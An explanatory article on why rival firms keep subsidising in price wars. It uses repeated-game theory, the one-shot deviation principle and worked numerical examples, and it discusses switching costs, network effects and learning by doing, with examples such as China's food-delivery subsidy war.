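# Why neither firm stops subsidising first: deterrence, waiting and failed truces in price wars

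## What is a subsidy war, and what does it mean that neither firm will stop first?

In a subsidy war, rival firms each charge less than they would if the other held back, often less than the product costs them. The subsidy may be a voucher, a discount or free delivery. Buyers care about the effective price, which is the posted price minus the subsidy. Economists treat subsidy wars as a kind of price war. They use game theory, the mathematical analysis of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to study why firms keep subsidising when both would earn more if both stopped.

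China's food-delivery war of 2025 and 2026 is a large recent case. The core local business of Meituan, the incumbent, went from a profit of 13.49 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to a loss of 14.07 billion in the third, according to *外卖大战打了一年半，三家都说自己在好转* (彻诺, 2026), a Chinese-language review of the companies' accounts.

*Toward an understanding of price wars* (Heil and Helsen, 2001) describes a fare war between two American bus companies, Greyhound and Peter Pan Trailways, on the route between New York and Washington. Peter Pan cut its one-way fare from $25 to $9.95. Greyhound then went to $7, Peter Pan to $6.95 and Greyhound to $5, which Peter Pan matched at once, but only for its first 20 passengers. The cuts took less than three weeks. Travel on the route quadrupled, but the companies lost money.

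Heil and Helsen found no standard definition of a price war. Some writers mean any spiral of undercutting, some a period of prices far below the industry's usual level, and some a punishment for breaking the industry's unwritten rules. Heil and Helsen's own definition requires at least one of seven conditions, with most weight on the condition that the pricing cannot last. Including that condition in the definition is awkward because economists dispute whether such pricing has to end. Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, argues from a model of Chinese platforms that below-cost pricing can be permanent. A definition based only on prices would apply whether or not the pricing can last.

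### Stopping alone, stopping together and leaving

"Stopping" can mean three things. In a unilateral stop, one firm ends its subsidy while the other keeps paying, as when Greyhound goes back to $25 and Peter Pan stays at $5. In a truce, both firms stay in the market and stop subsidising, so every passenger pays $25 again. In an exit, one firm leaves the market for good, and the survivor can charge whatever the remaining competition allows. "Neither firm will stop first" means that neither will make a unilateral stop, though either may still much prefer a truce to the war.

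Buyers may see a truce differently, since on the bus route it would have multiplied the lowest fare by five. Heil and Helsen think that buyers can still lose from a price war later, through poorer quality and through coming to expect prices that no firm can sustain. Chen goes further and argues that a long enough subsidy war leaves society as a whole worse off, because firms cannot spend the same money on innovation. The proof is weak because it discounts buyers' future gains but counts future innovation losses at full value, so the total losses must eventually exceed the gains, however small the loss each year. Whether a truce benefits anyone besides the two firms therefore depends on the market, but buyers feel the higher price at once.

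### The game played once

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to subsidise or hold back for a single month, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their profits in millions, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A subsidises** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Slantchev (2004) uses the same figures in the *Game Theory* lecture notes on repeated games. The one-month argument would work with any other figures in the same order.

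If B subsidises, A earns 1 million by subsidising too and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A earns 3 million by subsidising and 2 million by holding back. Subsidising earns A an extra 1 million either way, so A does not have to guess what B will do. This makes subsidising a strictly dominant choice, which Bonanno (2015), in the open textbook *Game Theory*, defines as one that yields more than every alternative whatever the other players do. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms subsidise and earn 1 million each, when they could have earned 2 million each by holding back.

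Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma. The firms could escape it with a binding contract, but antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on prices. Bonanno gives this situation as an example of a non-cooperative game, in which the players cannot make binding agreements even if they can talk.

In the table, each firm still makes a small profit during the war. If every figure were 2 lower, each firm would lose 1 million a month in the war, and subsidising would still be the better reply to whatever the other firm does. But a firm that loses money every month might do better to leave the market, an option the table doesn't include.

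A bigger omission is that the table covers only one month. Some of the customers who switch to B in March will still be with B in April, out of habit or because B's app has their address and card saved. B will also have seen what A did in March and can respond to it. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, starts from the point that a firm that knows a price cut may set off a war has to weigh present gains and losses against future ones. The table may even get the timing of the loss wrong. It shows a firm that stops alone as worse off immediately, but a real firm would also stop paying for the subsidy, so its accounts may improve for a while before they reflect the loss of customers.

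### Adding the months that follow

When the game lasts many months, a firm needs a strategy, which in game theory is a complete plan for what it will do in every month after every possible course of events. For example, a firm's strategy might be to hold back in the first month and then do whatever B did the month before. Subsidising in March is a single action that a strategy might include.

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither firm can raise its own profit by changing its strategy while the other firm keeps to its own. The outcome need not be good for either firm. In the one-month game, the firms are in a Nash equilibrium when both subsidise, although both would prefer a different outcome.

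When the game lasts many months, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a firm would not carry out. Suppose B plans to give meals away free for ever if A subsidises even once. If A believes this, A holds back, B never has to act on the plan, and the two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. But if A did subsidise, carrying out the threat would ruin B, so B presumably would not do it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur. In games with discounting, it is enough to test departures from those strategies that last one period.

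Discounting is how the firms compare money at different dates. The discount factor, written δ, is what one unit of money next period is worth today, and it lies between 0 and 1. A patient firm, or one that can borrow cheaply, has a δ close to 1. A profit of 1 in every month for ever, starting now, is worth

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which comes to 10 when δ is 0.9. Of that 10, this month supplies 1 and all later months together supply 9. The 9 is the continuation value: the present worth of all a firm's profits from the next period on, given how both firms will play. A firm deciding whether to stop alone has to add two things, this month's profit and the continuation value that its choice leaves it with.

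The continuation value depends partly on the state, the facts carried over from the past that affect future profits. In a subsidy war, the main one is market share. In Chen's model, when posted prices are equal, a firm's share next period is its current share plus an amount proportional to its subsidy minus its rival's, plus random noise. If A alone stops subsidising, its rival's subsidy is larger, and A starts the next period with fewer customers.

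A Markov strategy sets the subsidy from the current state alone. If A follows one and holds 60 percent of the market, it offers the same subsidy whether it gained those customers by breaking a truce or because B's app failed for a week. Maskin and Tirole summarise this as "bygones are bygones". Two such strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other from every state.

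Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly because it reduces the number of equilibria, which makes a model's predictions sharper, and partly because it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality. But it makes truces harder to study. To punish a rival for breaking a truce, a firm has to remember who broke it, and a market share usually doesn't carry that information. When the monthly table is repeated with no state at all, the only equilibrium that satisfies the restriction is for both firms to subsidise every month.

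### Why price wars last

Economists have four main accounts of why a price war lasts. In the simplest, a low price is each firm's best reply in any single period, as in the table, and the war continues because the firms face the same choice every month. In another, the subsidy is an investment in market share, which the firm expects to pay off later, either in the same market or, as Chen argues, in neighbouring ones such as consumer lending.

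The war may also be a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by waiting and whoever gives in first gets less than the other. Maskin and Tirole's earlier paper *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* is the classic source for a version in which two firms have cut their prices as low as they will go and each hopes the other will raise its price first.

Finally, the war may be a punishment for a firm that broke a truce, or seemed to. The threat of low prices gives firms a reason to keep a truce. Zhang and Round (2011), in *Price wars and price collusion in China's airline markets*, call the breakdown of collusion the conventional reason for a price war. But a war can also start without any cheating. Slade (1992), in *Vancouver's Gasoline-Price Wars*, studied a petrol market where unexpected shifts in demand set off the wars, and the stations then had to work out what the new conditions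 were.

The accounts differ on why a firm refuses to stop first. If subsidising is the best reply each month, or a profitable investment, the firm would carry on even if it knew the rival would never yield. In a war of attrition, it carries on only because the rival might yield. A firm punishing a breach has reason to keep going for a time so that its next threat will be believable.

### Is the war an equilibrium, and is there a peaceful one too?

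These are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The monthly table, repeated forever, shows why.

Suppose both firms always subsidise. If A holds back for a month, it earns 0 instead of 1 million, and B still subsidises the next month, so A gains nothing by holding back. The war is therefore an equilibrium for any value of δ. LSE's lecture handout *Repeated Games* proves the general result that repeating a one-period equilibrium for ever is always subgame perfect.

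Suppose both firms follow a trigger strategy, which keeps a truce until someone breaks it and then returns to war, in this case permanently. With δ at 0.9, a firm that keeps the truce earns 2 a month for ever, which is worth 20. A firm that breaks it earns 3 this month and 1 a month from then on, which is worth 3 + 9 = 12. Neither firm wants to break the truce, and the threat to return to war is believable because the war is itself an equilibrium. Slantchev shows that with these payoffs the truce holds whenever δ is at least one half. The firms don't need to communicate for this to be an equilibrium, but they do need to arrive at the same strategy somehow. Economists call it tacit coordination when firms settle on the same conduct without any agreement or exchange of promises.

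So for every δ from one half upwards, the same two firms with the same profits have both a warlike equilibrium and a peaceful one. That neither firm gains by stopping alone therefore does not mean that the firms cannot stop, though Chen infers the second from the first. Chen asks whether the firms could tacitly coordinate on lower subsidies and answers that they could not, but the proposition behind the answer concerns a firm that cuts its own subsidy to zero while its rival keeps paying. Chen describes the war as "sustained by mutual deterrence, not coordination", which may well explain why a unilateral stop fails, but does not rule out a truce between firms that remember what the other did last month.

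Firms in a subsidy war are not necessarily making a mistake, even when a peaceful equilibrium exists. If a firm's rival will subsidise next month whatever the firm does, its best response is to subsidise too, however patient it is and however much both would gain from a truce.

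## How can one check whether a firm would gain by stopping alone?

A firm can depart from a subsidy war in infinitely many ways. It can stop in March only, in every second month or for good, and it can make any of these plans depend on what its rival has done so far. Game theorists avoid checking every plan by using the one-shot deviation principle. A one-shot deviation is a departure from a strategy in a single period, after which the firm follows the strategy again. Under the principle, if firms discount future profits and no firm can gain by a one-shot deviation at any point in the game, then no firm can gain by a longer or more complicated departure either. The strategies then form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

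In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the idea to a 1965 paper by David Blackwell on dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long chain of decisions into single steps. Blackwell's problem had only one decision-maker, but the result carries over to games because, once B's strategy is fixed, A is like a single decision-maker planning in a known environment.

### A worked example

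Suppose each firm earns a margin of a = 10 a month on each customer before any subsidy, and both firms pay a subsidy of s = 6 per customer. The discount factor δ is 0.9. Customers stay where they are while both firms subsidise. A firm that stops alone for a month keeps its customers during that month, but a fraction λ = 0.2 of them then move to the rival for good. The rival subsidises every month, whatever the firm does.

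In the war, a customer yields 10 − 6 = 4 a month, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 in all. In a truce, the same customer would yield 10 a month, which is worth 100 in all. Each firm would gain 60 per customer if both stopped.

Now let one firm stop for one month and then go back to subsidising. It saves 6 per customer straight away. From the next month on, it is missing a fifth of its customers, each worth 40, so it loses

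0.9 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2.

The stop costs more than it saves, and the firm is left with 38.8 per original customer instead of 40.

The firm's accounts would not show this for some time. Profit per original customer rises from 4 to 10 in the month of the stop, then settles at 3.2, which is 0.8 below the wartime level. The lower profit takes eight months to use up the saving, or eighteen with discounting. A manager who judged the stop by its first six months would therefore consider it a success.

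Stopping for good does worse. The firm earns 10 in the first month, 8 in the second from the four-fifths who remain, 6.4 in the third and so on. The discounted total is

10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 10/(1 − 0.72) = 35.7,

again below 40. Intermediate plans give intermediate results: a stop of two months leaves the firm with 37.9 and a stop of three months with 37.3. None of these longer calculations was necessary, because the principle guarantees that they will agree with the one-month test.

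### Why a single month is enough

Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, proves the principle in two steps. Suppose some plan with infinitely many stops raised the firm's value by 1 per customer. With δ at 0.9, everything from the 45th month onwards makes up less than 1 per cent of the value of a steady income, and later months count for even less. So after some month, nothing the firm does can change its value by as much as half of that gain. If the firm follows the plan until then and subsidises ever after, it still comes out ahead, with only a finite number of stops.

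The second step is to check these stops one at a time, starting with the last. If the firm gains by that stop, compared with subsidising from then on, the stop is a profitable one-shot deviation. If not, the firm can cancel it without losing anything, and the stop before it becomes the last one. If no stop were profitable, the firm could cancel them all and return to its original strategy without losing anything. But the plan gained over that strategy, so at least one stop must be profitable on its own. In the worked example, no stop is profitable. Cancelling the second month of a two-month stop raises the firm's value from 37.9 to 38.8, and cancelling the first month brings it back to 40.

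Only the first step needs discounting. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, gives a deliberately artificial game in which the principle fails without it. One person chooses between *a* and *b* for ever and receives 1 if they choose *a* infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Someone who always chooses *b* gets 0 and cannot improve on this by switching to *a* any finite number of times. They would have to switch infinitely often to gain, and the one-shot test covers only single switches.

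The same failure can occur in the monthly table from the previous section if firms care only about their average profit over an infinite future. Suppose B always subsidises and A always holds back, so A's average profit is 0. If A subsidised in a single month, it would earn an extra 1 million, but this would not change its long-run average. A's strategy therefore passes the one-shot test, although A could average 1 million a month by always subsidising. Brice (2026) studies games with average payoffs in *The Weak Negotiation Function*. In these games, if strategies pass the one-shot test, no player can gain by departing from them any finite number of times, but they may still not be an equilibrium.

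Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, states the general requirement, called continuity at infinity. The longer two courses of play agree, the closer the difference between their payoffs must get to zero, however they diverge afterwards. Discounting ensures this when monthly profits have an upper limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would not do so if profits could grow by more than a ninth every month, because they would grow faster than discounting reduced them. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) derives a closely related result from a weaker condition, but a subsidy war in a market of limited size meets the stronger one.

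### Why the test must cover every state

The figure of 7.2 is based on a value of 40 for each lost customer, which is right only if the firm goes back to subsidising once it has fewer customers. So one also has to check whether a firm with 80 customers would lose by stopping, then a firm with 64, and so on.

In the worked example, one calculation answers all of these questions. The saving and the loss are both proportional to the number of customers, so the comparison is the same for a firm with 5 customers as for one with 5 million. In other markets the answer can depend on the firm's size. Chen assumes that an incumbent whose market share falls below a minimum becomes worthless, because a delivery app with too few users can no longer attract restaurants. If the worked example had such a minimum, a firm that would fall below it after one stop would stand to lose 0.9 × 40 = 36 per customer,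 against a saving of 6. A firm well above the minimum risks less by stopping. Chen tests only one alternative, a complete stop by the incumbent, in one state, the market share at which the war has settled. A full check would need the other states too, even if a complete stop loses money at this share.

Some of the states to check never occur if both players keep to their strategies. In one, B would have to carry out the previous section's threat to give meals away for ever. If A believes the threat, B never has to act on it, so checking only the states that occur would not show that B would do better by backing down.

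A check that skips such states can even pass strategies that are not a Nash equilibrium. Ali sets an exercise on tit-for-tat, the strategy from the previous section in which a firm holds back first and then copies its rival's last move. Restated for firms, the payoffs are 3 a month each if both hold back and 1 each if both subsidise. A firm that subsidises alone earns 4, and its rival loses 1. If both firms follow tit-for-tat, they hold back for ever, and with δ = 0.3 each firm's profits are worth 4.29.

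Suppose A subsidises in the first month and then returns to tit-for-tat. The firms then take turns subsidising, each copying the other's last move, and A's profits are worth 4.07, less than the 4.29 from mutual restraint. A therefore gains nothing from this one-shot deviation. But if A subsidises for ever, it earns 4 once and 1 a month afterwards, worth 4.43 in all. The first test did not reveal this gain because it covered only a departure from the path of mutual restraint. After A's first subsidy, tit-for-tat requires A to hold back while B subsidises, but A would do better to subsidise again, so tit-for-tat fails a one-shot test in that state. When every state is tested, tit-for-tat fails for every value of δ in Ali's game, because a firm patient enough to accept its punishment is too patient to be willing to punish.

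### How large a subsidy can the war support?

The worked example becomes a general condition if letters replace the numbers. A one-month stop saves s. It loses a fraction λ of the customers from next month on, each worth (a − s)/(1 − δ). Stopping alone therefore loses money when

s < δλ(a − s)/(1 − δ).

Since s appears on both sides, it helps to collect the terms:

s < a × δλ/(1 − δ + δλ).

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.18/0.28, or about 6.43, so the firms keep paying a subsidy of 6. At a subsidy of 7, a customer would be worth only 30 in the war, and a firm would gain by stopping for one month, since it would save 7 and lose 5.4. A larger subsidy makes stopping more attractive because it raises the saving and makes the customers at risk less valuable.

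Comparing the war with a permanent stop gives the same limit. Continuing the war is worth (a − s)/(1 − δ) per customer and stopping permanently is worth a/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). These are equal when s is 6.43.

The table gives the limit when one number changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Largest subsidy at which stopping alone loses money |
|---|---|
| None | 6.43 |
| δ = 0.8 | 4.44 |
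| δ = 0.95 | 7.92 |
| λ = 0.1 | 4.74 |
| λ = 0.3 | 7.30 |
| a = 9 | 5.79 |
| a = 12 | 7.71 |

More patient firms will fight with larger subsidies, because stopping alone costs them more in later profits from the customers they lose. But patience also makes a truce easier to keep, as the previous section explained, because a firm that breaks it gives up later profits. Knowing that both firms are patient is therefore not enough to tell whether they will fight or make peace.

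A discount factor of 0.9 a month would be very low if it reflected only a firm's impatience, but Ali points out that δ can also include the chance that the game will end. If a new technology or law has some chance each month of wiping out the market, later profits from a customer are worth less today, and firms have less reason to compete for that customer.

An outside observer rarely knows a firm's exact discount factor, but may not need to. With a subsidy of 6, stopping alone loses money for every δ above about 0.88. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call strategies a Blackwell equilibrium if they remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The war in the example is a Blackwell equilibrium if the only choice is between paying 6 and paying nothing.

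The effect of customer loyalty depends on which firm customers are loyal to. If few of a firm's own customers leave when the subsidy ends, λ is small and the firm can afford to stop. At a subsidy of 6, it can do so only if it keeps at least five-sixths of them. But if the customers who have left are loyal to the rival, the firm can't easily win them back, which makes stopping more expensive.

The example takes the extreme case, in which no lost customers return. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of them come back each month once the firm subsidises again. The loss from a one-month stop falls from 7.2 to about 5.0, which is less than the saving of 6, so the firm should stop. The stop would break even at a return rate of a little over 2 per cent a month. The example's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that customers leave for good, and anyone applying the test to a real firm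 would need to know how many customers return as well as how many leave.

If the margin falls by a tenth, so does the largest subsidy that the war can support. With a margin of 9, a subsidy of 6 leaves 3 a month, and a customer is worth 30. Stopping then saves 6 and loses 5.4, so a firm would gain by stopping alone. Higher costs for couriers or ingredients could therefore end a war that the same firms would otherwise have continued.

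### Cutting the subsidy by half

A firm can also cut only part of the subsidy. If it halves the subsidy from 6 to 3 for one month, it saves 3 per customer. If 5 per cent of its customers then leave for good, it loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8 per customer, so it gains from the cut. If 10 per cent leave, it loses 3.6 and is worse off. The firm breaks even when about 8.3 per cent leave.

Ten per cent is half of the 20 per cent who leave after a complete stop. If customers respond in proportion to the cut, halving the subsidy brings half the saving and half the loss of a complete stop, so the firm gains from both or from neither. The results can differ when the response is uneven. Many customers may not notice that a voucher is worth 3 instead of 6, but notice at once when there is no voucher. The firm then gains by trimming the subsidy even though it would lose by ending it, so the war is not an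 equilibrium. This is another reason why Chen's single alternative is not enough.

The firm could also raise its subsidy. Suppose two firms of equal size pay 6 each, and customers respond to an increase as they do to a cut. Raising the subsidy to 9 for a month costs 3 and wins 10 per cent more customers, worth 3.6, so each firm would want to raise it. With this proportional response, the firms would have a reason to keep raising the subsidy until it reached about 6.67, where an extra 1 spent on customers brings in exactly 1. The worked example leaves out such increases by assuming that neither firm can pay more than 6.

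### When the firm loses money on every customer

So far the firms have made a profit during the war, though less than they could have. Now suppose the subsidy is s = 12. Each customer brings in 10 and costs 12, so the firm loses 2 per customer every month.

If the war will never end, a customer is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, so the firm is better off without that customer. Stopping for one month saves 12. Losing a fifth of the customers, which previously counted against stopping, now gains the firm another 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6. Greater patience doesn't change this, because the largest subsidy allowed by the general condition approaches the margin of 10 as δ approaches 1 but never reaches it. A permanent war with subsidies above the margin therefore fails the test, unless customers bring the firm some other benefit.

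This is a difficulty for Chen's model, in which firms set their posted prices equal to cost, so every subsidy is a loss. The entrant earns something from its customers in neighbouring markets, but Chen assumes for simplicity that the incumbent earns nothing there, so market share is worth nothing to the incumbent. It can never do better than break even, and it can do that by paying no subsidy.

In Chen's model, the incumbent is deterred from stopping if it would save less than the discounted fall in its value. An incumbent with no value to lose cannot meet this condition, so in the model as written it would gain by stopping. Chen expects the results to hold when both firms earn something in neighbouring markets, provided the entrant earns sufficiently more. The argument requires the incumbent to have some income of this kind, because otherwise it has no value to lose.

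The prospect of a truce can take its place. Keep the subsidy at 12, and suppose that each month of war has a 0.25 chance of being the last. A customer is worth 100 once the truce begins. Write W for what a customer is worth at the start of a month of war. The firm loses 2 this month, and next month the customer is worth 100 with probability 0.25 and W with probability 0.75:

W = −2 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × W).

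Solving this gives W ≈ 63.1. The average of the two possibilities for next month is then 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 63.1, or about 72.3. If the firm stops for one month, it saves 12 and loses

0.9 × 0.2 × 72.3 ≈ 13.0.

So the firm keeps paying the subsidy when the war should last four more months on average, though it would stop at once if the war were endless. It accepts a loss of 2 per customer a month in order to have as many customers as possible when the truce begins.

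The result is sensitive to how likely the firm thinks a truce is. If it puts the chance at 0.2 a month, the loss from stopping falls to about 11.8, just below the saving of 12, so the firm stops. The break-even chance is about 0.21. Good news about a truce can therefore make firms less willing to stop alone. If a rumour raised its estimate from 0.2 to 0.25, a firm that was about to stop would keep subsidising at a loss.

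This calculation also assumes that the truce is equally likely whether or not the firm stops.

### A rival that does not respond

The one-shot test holds the rival's strategy fixed. If that strategy includes a response to a stop, the value of the later months has to reflect that response. In the worked example, the rival keeps paying 6 whatever happens, so the loss of 1.2 per customer from a one-month stop is the loss against a rival that does not respond.

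This loss is small compared with the 60 per customer that a truce would add. If the chance that the rival would respond by agreeing to a truce from the next month on were more than 1 in 36, the firm would gain by stopping, even after losing a fifth of its customers. But the rival might instead take the stop as a sign of weakness and fight for longer.

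## Why can a customer won today be worth a loss today?

The firm in the previous section paid 12 a month for customers who brought in only 10, because it expected a truce. It may not need one if it can limit the subsidy to new customers. Suppose it pays 12 in a customer's first month and nothing afterwards, and that, as in the worked example, a fifth of its unsubsidised customers leave each month for a rival that still pays. The firm loses 2 in the first month. In every later month it earns 10 from each customer who is still there, so a customer won is worth

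−2 + 10 × 0.72/(1 − 0.72) = 23.7,

where 0.72 is the discount factor of 0.9 times the 0.8 who stay. The firm could pay up to 35.7 in the first month before it lost money overall.

This works only because most customers stay when a rival offers them a better deal. Switching may be a nuisance, or the product may be better because so many other people use it. A firm that has already sold more may also produce more cheaply, which raises its margin on every customer. In each case, market share today adds to profit later. It can also do so when customers go on to use the firm's other businesses.

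### Switching costs

A switching cost is whatever a buyer gives up by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to learn a new program or the points in a loyalty scheme. In their survey of the research, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) cite a study that puts the average implicit cost of switching between breakfast cereals at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. They warn that such estimates assume buyers think only about the current purchase.

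In the simplest model in the survey, two identical firms compete for one buyer over two periods, without discounting. In an example where the product costs 20 to supply in each period and switching supplier costs the buyer 6, the firm that made the first sale can charge just under 26 in the second period. Its rival cannot charge less than 20 without a loss, and switching would cost the buyer another 6. Both firms foresee this, so they bid the first-period price down to 14. The winner loses 6 on the first sale and recovers it on the second. The buyer pays 40 in total, the same as without switching costs.

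When firms compete this closely, they spend all the future profit from customers on subsidies to win them, so a firm that stopped subsidising would be no worse off. A firm loses by stopping only if it would have kept part of that profit, for example because some buyers prefer its product.

Low prices can also continue forever without any firm trying to drive out another. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market with free entry in which new firms sell to newcomers and established firms sell only to their own customers. With the same costs, a δ of 0.9 and a 0.8 chance that a customer is still in the market next period, newcomers pay 15.68 and everyone else pays 21.68. Each firm loses 4.32 on a new customer and, on average, earns that back later. Viewed alone, the offers to newcomers would look like permanent selling below cost.

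In *Price Wars Caused by Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1989) models a temporary price war over four periods, with new firms entering after the second. The entrants start with low prices and raise them in the following period. The incumbent cuts its price either just before they arrive or when they arrive, depending on the size of the switching costs, and later raises it again. Klemperer interprets a cut before they arrive as limit pricing, which means keeping prices low to make entry less attractive. Prices recover without a truce or any firm leaving the market.

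In a market with switching costs, a firm that stops subsidising while its rival continues mainly loses new customers, who sign up with the rival and are then expensive to win back. The loss is therefore large in a young market, where many people are choosing a supplier for the first time, and much smaller once nearly everyone has chosen.

### When a large firm prefers to charge more

The calculations above assume that a firm can charge new and old customers different prices. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it must choose between a low price that captures market share and a high price that profits from its existing customers. Economists call these investing and harvesting, and Klemperer (1995) surveys the choice between them.

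Suppose a subsidy of 6 per customer would attract 100 newcomers, and existing customers would also receive it but would stay without it. A firm with 900 customers would pay the subsidy to 1,000 people, or 60 for each newcomer. A firm with 100 customers would pay it to 200 people, or 12 for each newcomer. If a newcomer is worth 40 to either firm, only the small firm gains by subsidising.

Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, study two firms in this position over an infinite number of periods. In the equilibrium they examine, each firm sets

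price = own cost + α + β × own market share last period + γ × (rival's cost − own cost),

where α, β and γ are positive constants. Because β is positive, the larger firm charges more and wins fewer newcomers. The gap between a firm's share and its long-run share shrinks each period to a fixed fraction of its former size, well below one half. If that fraction were 0.3, one of two identical firms with 70 per cent of the market would have 56 per cent a period later and about 52 per cent after that.

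Even the smaller firm has a reason not to fight too hard for customers. If it lets its rival win more of them today, the rival will have more existing customers to profit from tomorrow and will charge a higher price. Farrell and Klemperer call this the fat-cat effect. It contradicts the idea that a firm should keep its rival small, because a larger rival competes less aggressively.

Beggs and Klemperer find that prices and profits are higher with switching costs than without them, partly because buyers respond less to a price cut if they expect it to be temporary and to face a higher price once they are tied to the firm. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices, unless buyers expect price cuts to last longer than their own tastes.

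The effect of switching costs is less simple in other models. In Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, the dominant firm also gives up market share by charging more, but competition becomes fiercer as the firms become more equal, and in the long run switching costs make the market more competitive. Rhodes, an economist at Oxford, likewise finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than later. According to Cabral (2012), most empirical studies suggest that switching costs raise prices, though some suggest the opposite.

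Switching costs are therefore a good explanation for introductory offers and for price wars that follow a firm's entry, but a weaker one for a long war between established firms. Established firms have existing customers they can profit from by charging more, and the model predicts that the larger firm will cut back its subsidies first.

Targeted vouchers weaken that prediction. If a firm can send vouchers only to its rival's customers, it gives no extra discount to its own, so having many customers no longer makes the offer expensive. In a two-firm model that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, both firms earn less in total when they can charge old customers a different price from everyone else than when each must charge a single price. A delivery app that knows who has ordered before can set separate prices far more easily than a petrol station can.

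### Network effects

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. The benefit may come directly from the other users, as in a messaging service, or indirectly, as when more diners on a delivery app attract more restaurants.

A firm that stops subsidising then loses customers and also earns less from those who stay. In the worked example, a one-month stop saved 6 per customer and lost 7.2. If the smaller network also makes the app less useful and permanently reduces the margin on each remaining customer from 10 to 9.8, each is worth 38 instead of 40 once the subsidy of 6 resumes. This raises the loss by 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, to 8.64.

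*Dynamic Price Competition with Network Effects* (Cabral, 2008 working paper; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2011) models two competing networks. In each period, one customer leaves the market, a new one arrives, and both firms set a price for joining. The new customer chooses a network and stays with it for life, and the firm keeps earning money from its members. The price of joining is the ordinary markup minus what winning this customer adds to the firm's future profits, so it can be below cost.

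Network size affects this price in two opposite ways. Newcomers will pay more to join a larger network, which gives the larger firm a reason to charge more. But over much of the range of network sizes, each extra customer adds more to a firm's value than the one before, which gives the larger firm a reason to charge less to win the next sale. In Cabral's computed examples, the result is a U-shaped pattern, with prices lowest when the firms are fairly equal in size. Firms with very large networks charge high prices because newcomers will pay them, and firms with very small networks do so because one more customer would hardly improve their prospects.

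Which effect dominates depends partly on who benefits from a bigger network. Cabral proves that, when firms put little weight on the future, a firm's price rises with the size of its network if users value a larger network and each user brings the firm the same later profit. Price falls with size if users don't care about size but each extra user brings the firm more later profit than the last.

With strong network effects, a small lead near an even split tends to grow. The lead is limited because a firm with nearly all the customers also loses nearly all the customers who leave. In Cabral's example with the strongest effects, the most common market shares are about 80 and 20 per cent. A firm near an even split therefore takes a large risk if it alone stops subsidising, because it may end up with the smaller share for a long time. A firm that is already far behind has much less to lose.

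### Learning by doing

Learning by doing means that a firm's costs fall as it gains experience. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) use this idea in *The Economics of Predation* to study when firms price so low that a rival may leave. They credit a 1994 paper by Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan with proving that learning can lead to such pricing, and they examine how common it is.

In the main example, a firm's first unit costs 10 to make, and the unit cost falls by a quarter each time the firm's experience doubles. The second unit costs 7.50 and the fourth 5.63. The cost reaches its minimum of about 3.25 at the fifteenth unit.

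Suppose firms A and B are each about to make their fourth unit. If A sits out the next four sales and B makes them all, B's eighth unit will cost 4.22, while A's fourth will still cost 5.63. A has missed the chance to lower its own costs and has also let B lower its costs. A firm has less reason to cut prices for the sake of learning as its costs approach the minimum, because it has less left to learn.

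### The two motives behind a low price

Besanko and colleagues separate these two consequences in the condition that each firm's price must satisfy. In each period one buyer arrives and buys from one of the two firms or from neither. The firm's best price satisfies

r − c + B + hD = 0.

Here *r* is marginal revenue, the extra revenue from cutting the price to make a sale slightly more likely, and *c* is the cost of the unit. Marginal revenue is lower than the price because a buyer who would have bought anyway also gets the price cut. A firm that ignored the future would set *r* equal to *c*.

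*B*, the advantage-building motive, is the firm's value if it makes the sale minus its value if neither firm does. *D*, the advantage-denying motive, is the firm's value if neither firm makes the sale minus its value if the rival does. *D* is multiplied by *h*, the probability that the rival gets the buyer if the firm does not, because winning a buyer who would otherwise have bought nothing denies the rival no advantage.

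In their model, *r* equals the price minus a markup, which is larger when buyers differ more in their tastes or when the firm is more likely to make the sale. The condition therefore becomes

price = c + markup − B − hD.

For example, with a cost of 10, a markup of 2, a *B* of 5, a *D* of 4 and an *h* of 0.75, the price is 10 + 2 − 5 − (0.75 × 4) = 4. The firm sells at 6 below cost, and the advantage-denying motive lowers the price by 3.

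The previous section's worked example contains only the advantage-building motive. The rival pays a subsidy of 6 whatever its size, so the firm loses the profit from departing customers but is not harmed further when they join the rival. Adding the other motive can keep a war going that would otherwise end. At a subsidy of 7, a one-month stop saved the firm 7 and lost it 5.4. Suppose the extra customers also make the rival a stronger competitor, so that each customer who stays with the firm is worth 27 instead of 30. The firm then loses another 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16. Its total loss is 7.56, which is more than the 7 it saves, so it no longer gains by stopping.

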